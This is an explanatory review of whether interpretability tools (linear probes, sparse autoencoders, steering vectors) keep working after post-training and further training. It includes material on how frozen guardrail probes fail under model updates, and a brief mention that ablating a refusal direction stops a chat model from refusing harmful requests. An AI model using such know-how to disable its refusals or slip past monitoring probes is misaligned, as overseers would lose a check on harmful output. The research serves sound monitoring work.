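# Do pretrained features, probes and steering vectors survive post-training and further training?

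## What are features, probes and steering vectors, and what does post-training do?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue passages from a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue text in almost any style but does not consistently answer questions. In post-training, developers train the same network further to produce a chat model, which follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines some requests. Many models are then trained further. A model produced by further training is a successor of the model it started from.

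Researchers can also detect some of what these networks compute internally, and sometimes change it. Nearly all of their methods are built for one particular set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. When further training changes the weights, the internal structures that those methods rely on may stay where they are, move or disappear.

### From text to directions

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is then a product, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, take as the starting point for describing all later training:

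$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model computes these probabilities from the input through a series of layers, often several dozen. It keeps a vector of numbers at each token position, and each layer adds to that vector a result computed from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses activations of 3,584 numbers in one 7-billion-parameter model and 5,120 in two larger ones. Its detector for harmful requests will serve as a running example.

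Take two prompts from XSTest, the test set he used: "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" They share their alarming verb, so a model that answers the first and refuses the second has to represent the difference somewhere. A property of the input that the model represents, such as harmfulness, is a feature. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation $h$ is then a sum of directions $w_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of its feature on that input:

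$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

The assumption often holds, but not always. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and the latitude of places among the properties that researchers have found along linear directions. They also list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They recommend limiting every claim of linearity to a specific model, layer, feature definition and dataset. A successor is strictly a new model, so linearity in its base model doesn't guarantee linearity in the successor.

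A model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if the features' directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that takes positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, the decoder is wrong on one in ten thousand. But a linear readout of $h$ never explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A linear detector's poor performance is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

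With more dimensions, linear readout becomes workable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read all of them linearly, to within a fixed error. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width. Their analysis also separates the direction $w_i$ along which a feature adds to the activation from the direction $b_i$ that reads it out. Projecting $h$ onto $b_i$ gives

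$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = f_i \langle b_i, w_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle b_i, w_j\rangle$$

where the second term is interference from other features. A good readout direction keeps that term small, and to do so it may have to point somewhat away from $w_i$.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody hands the researcher a list of a model's features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of estimating one without labels. It is a small network, trained on a great many activations from one layer, that computes

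$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

The first step turns the activation into a long list $z$ of latents, most of which the function $\sigma$ sets to zero. The second rebuilds the activation as a sum of the columns of $D$, one direction per latent, weighted by the few nonzero latents. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$ plus a penalty on the active latents. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

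Ideally, one latent is active on requests for help with violence and on little else. But a latent is only an estimate of a feature, and it can be a bad one. Shi and colleagues describe dictionaries that split one feature into several latents, or whose general latent doesn't activate when a more specific one applies. They also report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If a latent seems to disappear between two models, either the dictionary or the training could be the cause.

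### Probes

When the property has a name in advance, a simpler tool will do. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the property from an activation. To build one for harmful requests, Tsatsos ran XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts through a base model, averaged the residual stream at one layer over the last eight tokens of each, and fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

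Fitting chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that best predict the labels. A cruder recipe needs no fitting at all. One subtracts the mean activation of the harmless prompts from the mean of the harmful ones and uses the difference as the direction,

$$w = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\|}$$

The two methods can give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression uses every training example and can find a better separation when the class means do not give the best one.

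Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 means that their averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. On types of prompt held out of training, Tsatsos's base-model probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that used only the prompt's text reached 0.728. So, at least on this test set, the probes were detecting more than alarming words.

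AUC measures ranking, so it can overstate the performance of a detector that must raise few false alarms. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of twelve small models. The average AUCs were close, at 0.982 for an optimised direction and 0.975 for the difference of means. But when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered the detector, the optimised direction caught 80% of harmful prompts and the difference of means caught 71%.

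Probes need little enough compute to run while a model is answering. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that check a model's answer for harmful content as it streams. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is in the activation, and testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction $v$ added to a model's activations while it runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Often $v$ is the difference of class means. *HARC* (2026) derives a refusal direction this way from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the activation just after the end of the user's instruction. The procedure goes back to Arditi et al. (2024), who found that adding such a direction makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it stops the model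 from refusing harmful ones. Latents can also be used for steering. He et al. looked for latents active on the words of a refusal and used them to push Qwen3 chat models towards refusing.

Measuring activations at a different token can give a different direction. The same prompts, measured at the last token of the instruction itself, yield what *HARC* treats as a separate direction for harmfulness. The way activations are summarised also matters. Llorente-Saguer took the maximum over the prompt's tokens and the value at the last token, both at the same layer, and got directions 73° apart. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A model's "harmfulness direction" therefore depends partly on the method used to find it, and a comparison between two models means little unless the method is the same for both.

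Steering also has side effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that, because of superposition, a direction estimated from limited data may include other properties that happened to occur with the intended one. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions under every method tested.

### The kinds of later training

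All further training adjusts the weights that pretraining produced. Methods differ in who writes the training text and what counts as an improvement.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The data are prompts paired with good answers, written by people or by other models. The objective, in the notation of Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, is to minimise

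$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is next-token prediction again, now on demonstrations of the wanted behaviour.

Preference training uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, people compare several answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. A penalty usually keeps it near a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that training maximises

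$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL measures how far two probability distributions differ. The penalty concerns output probabilities, and nothing in it requires the activations behind them to stay where they were. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and works on pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. It minimises

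$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ here the logistic function. Unlike the reinforcement-learning version, it generates no fresh answers during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) observes. For scale, the preference data for the open model OLMo 3 came to about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

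Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer earns 1 or 0. GRPO, a common method, raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is why *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as reshaping attempts the model already makes.

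In distillation, one model, the student, is trained using supervision from another, the teacher. One method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1 distilled models by training existing models on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position.

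Continued pretraining trains a model on different documents with the original pretraining objective. Developers use it to add a subject area or to let the model handle longer text. It often comes between pretraining and post-training, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this stage mid-training.

Post-training stages and their order vary between models. OLMo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports distillation followed by DPO, and later two supervised stages between two rounds of reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models often skip preference training. A result about one post-training pipeline therefore may not hold for another.

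### What might persist

Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that makes new behaviour possible from training that reshapes behaviour the model could already produce. Their distinction concerns outputs, but we can also ask whether post-training creates features inside the model or reuses existing ones. When a chat model refuses to explain how to kill a person, it may be using a harmfulness feature that the base model learned from news reports and crime novels, and post-training may have only linked that feature to refusal. Alternatively, post-training may have created the feature.

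The other, practical question is whether tools built on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) work on the next. An auditor who has a probe for harmful requests can apply it unchanged to the next checkpoint or refit it there. The two questions can have different answers, because a feature might survive along a direction the old probe no longer detects.

Rebuilding a probe for a successor model takes labelled prompts, the successor's activations and another fit. Each of Tsatsos's four base models had at least two successors within months. Training new sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries takes far more compute. Shi and colleagues cite a suite of more than 400 SAEs, built for the Gemma 2 models, that took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

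The answers also matter for safety review. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to software review, where engineers read what changed since the last version instead of the whole program. It calls the equivalent for models "model diffing" and proposes crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once, as a tool for it. This approach saves effort only if most of the model stays the same. If post-training creates many new features, a catalogue made on the base model will have gaps in the behaviours that post-training introduced, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to check.

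## What has to stay the same for a feature or probe to persist?

Suppose that a model represents whether a request is harmful, and that its developer then trains it further. A researcher who reports that the feature persisted could mean any of five things:

- A refitted probe, trained anew on the successor's activations, still separates harmful from harmless requests.
- A frozen probe, fitted before the further training and applied unchanged, still separates them.
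- The feature is active on the same requests as before.
- Adding the feature's direction to the activations still has the same effect on behaviour.
- The model's answer still depends on the feature.

One of these can easily change while another stays the same. In a simple picture, earlier layers write harmfulness into the residual stream along some direction, and later layers produce a refusal when the activation reaches far enough along it. Further training could change this arrangement in several ways.

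| What training changes | Refitted probe works | Frozen probe works | Active on the same requests | Same effect when pushed | Answer depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction turns by 90° and later layers follow it | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Later layers stop responding to the direction | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The feature grows by the same amount on every request, harmless ones included | yes | yes, but its threshold is off | no | yes | yes |
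| Earlier layers stop computing the feature | no | no | no | yes | no |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of the five claims are equivalent. In the last row, a steering vector can keep working after the feature has gone because later layers still respond to the direction, even if no earlier layer writes to it.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, froze them, and fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. Depending on the LoRA variant, the frozen probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in 43% to 54% of the combinations of model, property and layer. In a check on 42 combinations, probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The information had mostly survived, but in directions the old probes no longer matched.

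A refitted probe may also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this for truth probes under different prompts. Between prompts that produced nearly the same rate of deception, the AUCs of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335, and those of a single frozen direction by only 0.025. But when the task changed, frozen directions fell to an AUC of 0.282 in one model where refitted probes reached 1.000, so it makes sense to report both.

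Checking whether a feature is active on the same inputs before and after training requires comparing its activations prompt by prompt. One can pass every checkpoint's activations through a single fixed SAE, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does, and record each latent's average activation and the share of examples on which it is active. But both measures can stay the same even if a latent is active on 5% of prompts before training and a different 5% afterwards.

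### What a rotation costs a frozen probe

Suppose harmful and harmless activations form two Gaussian clouds. Both have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres are $d'\sigma$ apart. The probe's direction runs from one centre to the other, so each class's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Now draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random and subtract their scores. The difference has mean $d'\sigma$ and, because the two variances add, standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

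$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

Let further training turn the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ while the probe stays where it was. The score depends only on the component of the activation along the probe's direction, so the gap between the class averages shrinks to $d'\sigma\cos\theta$. The clouds are round, so the spread of the scores is still $\sigma$, and

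$$\mathrm{AUC}(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With $d' = 2$, the AUC is 0.92 at 0°, 0.89 at 30°, 0.76 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°. Beyond 90° it drops below 0.5, and the probe ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones. A refitted probe would score 0.92 at every angle. Small rotations lower the AUC only slightly because the cosine changes little near 0°. The rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured would lower it only to between 0.91 and 0.88.

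### Clouds that are not round

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a probe direction $w$, a difference of class means $\Delta\mu$ and a within-class covariance $\Sigma$, which records how widely each class spreads in every direction, the separation is

$$d'_w = \frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

A rotation can change the denominator as well as the numerator. Say the clouds have spread 1 along the probe's direction and spread $s$ along a second direction, and training turns the clouds and their centres together towards the second direction. The frozen probe is left with

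$$d'(\theta) = \frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{\cos^2\theta + s^2\sin^2\theta}}$$

Starting again from $d' = 2$, the AUC is:

| Rotation | Low-variance second direction ($s = 0.2$) | Round clouds ($s = 1$) | High-variance second direction ($s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 60° | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the data barely vary along the second direction, the rotation shrinks the gap and the spread almost in proportion, so the probe loses almost nothing until the angle is very large. Large variation along that direction adds noise to the score, and a 30° rotation then harms the probe as much as a 60° rotation did with round clouds.

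The distilled models that Tsatsos tested look more like the low-variance case. His transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by a probe trained on the successor, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by $\cos\theta$. This is suggestive at best, since it rests on only four models.

Accurate probes may be more exposed to noise than crude ones. The direction that best separates two Gaussian classes with the same covariance is the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, which tilts away from high-variance directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between this discriminant and the difference of means, $\Delta\mu$, in three chat models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Much of the better probes' accuracy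 came from avoiding noise, and a rotation can bring that noise back. Duan's related guess is that probes for personal information failed most often because such fine-grained features may lie along low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces.

The result also depends on whether the clouds rotate with their centres. If only the centres move, the frozen probe's separation is $d'\cos\theta$ for any value of $s$. With $s = 0.2$ and a 30° turn, the frozen probe keeps most of its original separation, at 1.7, but a refitted probe would now reach 5.3.

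### The same ranking with the wrong threshold

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts centre on −1 and those of harmful prompts on +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a filter flags every prompt scoring above 0. It flags 16% of harmless prompts and 84% of harmful ones. If further training raises every score by 1, the filter flags half of the harmless prompts. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. If training instead lowered every score by 1, the problem would be harder to notice in use, because the filter would flag only 2% of harmless prompts while missing half of the harmful ones.

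When a probe's scores on harmless prompts rise or spread out, its false-positive rate grows by a larger factor at a strict threshold than at a loose one. If those scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of the prompts sits 2.3 standard deviations above the mean score. Raising the mean by one standard deviation increases the rate to 9%, and widening the spread by 30% increases it to nearly 4%.

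Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 updates of public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts before the update. Afterwards, the false-positive rate had at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came between the Mistral-7B base model and its chat version. Between the first and second versions of that chat model, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

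Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores. These two statistics, measured after the update, accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. In the nine tests of their first phase, Shire and Kim corrected the rate without new labels. They scored benign prompts on the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target.

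However, a new threshold can't restore lost separation. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) used artificial scores to compare the effects of a shift in scores and a weaker signal. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened. Regressing the new scores on the old ones can distinguish the two, because a pure shift changes the intercept while a weaker signal lowers the slope.

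### Why cosine similarity misleads

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is the usual measure of how far a direction has moved. When the activations in each class vary equally in all directions, it equals the fraction of the separation between classes that a frozen probe keeps, but for real activations it can be a very poor estimate of that fraction.

Cosine similarity between two activations can be high even when most of their coordinates are unrelated, because a few coordinates can dominate it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a handful of values up to 100,000 times larger than the others, in fixed coordinates and nearly constant across inputs. Suppose two activations each have 4,096 coordinates, with one coordinate equal to 1,000 in both and every other coordinate independently set to +1 or −1 at random. Their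 cosine is about $1{,}000{,}000 / 1{,}004{,}095 = 0.996$, although 4,095 of the coordinates are unrelated. The model's performance depends on these large values, but they carry little information about the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting them to zero severely damages performance, while replacing them with their averages does little harm.

Subtracting one class mean from the other removes the constant part of a large coordinate, but the noise left in that coordinate can still outweigh all the others. In one model family, Tsatsos got unscaled cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts he held out. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already traced the variation in cosine similarity in earlier language models to between one and five dimensions, and recommended standardising the coordinates before computing it.

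High similarity between whole activations can also hide changes in individual features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 chat model on a logical-inference task. At a late layer, the fine-tuned model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, while the latents of a fixed SAE on the same text had a similarity of only 0.557. The lower figure may overstate the change, because a latent can switch on or off when its input moves only slightly across the threshold.

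Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 raises it to 0.98. If the weights applied to that coordinate are divided by 10, the next layer still computes the same thing. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that in some linear models training does not determine these scales, so the cosines are arbitrary. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the point to any invertible linear change of coordinates. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the unconstrained scales cause the problem, and that normalising the vectors as part of training removes it.

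For two checkpoints of one model, a practical remedy is to divide both sets of activations by the same standard deviations. Tsatsos used the base model's standard deviations for both. Using each model's own instead changed his cosine similarities by at most 0.013 at the layers he used.

Sampling error remains. If one splits the prompts in half and estimates the same difference of means from each half, in the same model, the expected cosine is, by Varshney's formula,

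$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts per class, $d$ the number of coordinates, and $\rho$ the distance between the class means in units of the within-class standard deviation per coordinate. With 100 prompts per class and means 0.2 standard deviations apart in each coordinate, $\kappa = 4$ and the expected cosine is 0.5. The two estimates then lie about 60° apart although the model is identical. A cosine between checkpoints therefore means little without the value that the same method gives within one checkpoint.

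### Why a successful probe does not show use

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely tends to occur with the property. Even if it detects the property itself, later layers may never use that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, when a model had output the wrong candidate, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

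*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether the SAE latents that make up a true/false probe also affect the output of a Gemma 2 chat model. It ranks the latents by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while removing the same number that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%. The probe's weights alone were therefore not enough to identify which latents mattered to the output.

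A model can also rely on information that a probe recovers poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects, swapping activations between images to see whether the predicted count changes. In the middle layers, swaps at the object positions changed the predicted count even though probes there recovered little about it. In the final layer, the probes recovered the count well, but the swaps had no effect.

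Model updates can also change a model's behaviour while a probe continues to work nearly as well as before. Duan found that quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, barely affected frozen probes, with median AUC losses of 0.002 to 0.006. Varshney cites another study in which 4-bit quantisation lowered refusal rates by 12 to 68 percentage points.

Steering instead measures how later layers respond when a researcher alters an activation. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. When they used linear maps to transfer directions between models of different families, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC, and the steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect.

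Training can also change the effect of steering along a direction. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a base model that induced backtracking in its distilled successor's reasoning but not in the base model itself. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) similarly reports that, during training, properties become readable by a probe before steering along the probe's direction has any effect. The output weights explain part of such differences. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of steering correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with how strongly those weights mapped the direction to the target word.

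Failing to steer a model with a feature is weak evidence that the model has stopped using that feature. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no relation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering, with a correlation of −0.002. But erasing the same concept from the activations lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so its answers did depend on the erased information.

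## What do weights and circuits show about post-training?

There are good reasons to expect post-training to reuse what pretraining built. It is short compared with pretraining, starts from the pretrained weights, and often penalises moving away from the original model, so strengthening an existing mechanism should be easier than building a new one. This conclusion is inferred, and the evidence for its premises is uneven.

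### Why reuse is expected

Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared checkpoints up to a million optimiser steps apart within the pretraining of one OLMo model. The whole preference stage of a smaller OLMo model took 2,955 steps. Steps vary in how much text they process, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The claim that post-training is short is also getting weaker, since developers now put substantial computing power into reinforcement learning, as *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out.

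Starting from pretrained weights favours reuse because of how gradient descent works. Take a toy network in which one weight $w$ computes harmfulness and a second weight $u$ turns it into a refusal, so that the strength of the refusal is $uw$. For a loss $L(uw)$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = w\,L'(uw), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = u\,L'(uw)$$

Suppose pretraining left $w = 1$ and $u = 0.01$, so the feature exists but nothing uses it. Then $u$ gets a full-sized gradient and grows quickly. If $w$ and $u$ are both 0.01, both gradients start about a hundred times smaller. A short training run could therefore connect an existing feature to refusal long before it could build the feature from scratch. Real networks are messier because they contain many half-useful features that training can also build on.

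Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to need a KL penalty to preserve more of a model's old abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, and some reinforcement-learning recipes also leave it out. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept more of their old abilities, and their output probabilities had changed less.

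Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it generates itself, which already have a fairly high probability under the model. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards text it would almost never have generated. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The size and sparsity of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting, which is a reason for caution about the weight counts below.

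### Early studies of reused circuits

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning removes an ability or only hides it. They pretrained small transformers on tasks involving artificial strings, such as counting how often the letter *a* occurs, and then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

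Models that had rarely counted *b* in pretraining took this shortcut and did well only on test strings where it worked. Pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count *a*, and a linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from their activations. Jain and colleagues called the small added transformation a "wrapper". Retraining these models to count *a* took about 3,000 iterations, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned only to count *b*. Retraining took between 100 and 1,000 iterations for models whose pretraining had covered *b* well.

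They repeated the test on models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. After 30 iterations of retraining, 44% to 88% of the models' stories had twists again, compared with 31% for a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models already produced more twists than the control before retraining, but two started at the same 12% as the control and reached 44% and 56%. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only a few stories.

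The wrapper result is strongest when fine-tuning uses a small learning rate. At a hundredth of the pretraining rate, a probe could still easily recover the old count. At a tenth, recovery got worse in the models that had rarely seen *b*.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) later studied how a full-sized language model, LLaMA-7B, keeps track of objects. Given a text that puts an apple in box F and six other objects in other boxes, the model has to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers searched for a circuit, meaning a set of components that can do the task together. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. The researchers replaced the signals between heads with signals from unrelated prompts and checked which replacements made the model worse at the task.

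The resulting circuit had 72 heads. Some of them find the position of the right box in the text and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues then took the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned successors, replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages, and measured accuracy:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
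| LLaMA-7B | nothing further | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored almost zero. Copying activations of the circuit's components from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B improved its performance, so the models' internal representations were still compatible. The chat model, Vicuna, is a very clear case of reuse. The arithmetic models also kept the old circuit, but it accounts for less of their ability.

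Preference training gave a similar picture in Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT2-medium less toxic and then looked for what had changed in its MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. Such a layer adds to the residual stream $x$ a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

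Each key vector $k_i$ determines when its value vector $v_i$ is added. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe and picked out the 128 value vectors closest to its direction. Many of these made insults and swear words more likely.

After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every parameter in the model kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. Instead, $x$ moved further from the toxic key vectors and activated them less.

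The shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. In this model, inactive neurons output a slightly negative number instead of zero. DPO moved their value vectors a little in one direction. Because the outputs were negative, these changes pushed $x$ slightly in the opposite direction, and together the pushes moved it away from the toxic region. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic key vectors by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

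The experiment covers one behaviour in a small, old model. The same probe guided the method that generated the toxic training examples and later identified the toxic vectors, so the result may be tidier than it would be with human preference data. Lee and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty spread the change so thinly, but did not test that.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

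A count of changed weights seemed to support the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and related methods. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They summarized the result as reinforcement learning updating about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

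The changed weights were in nearly every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all other weights frozen, the new models did as well as the originals or slightly better. Dropping the KL penalty barely changed the share of weights left unchanged, from 69.8% to 68.8%. This counts somewhat against the guess about the penalty in the toxicity study. The similarity of the training text to the model's own output mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, compared with about 7% for DPO on unfamiliar text.

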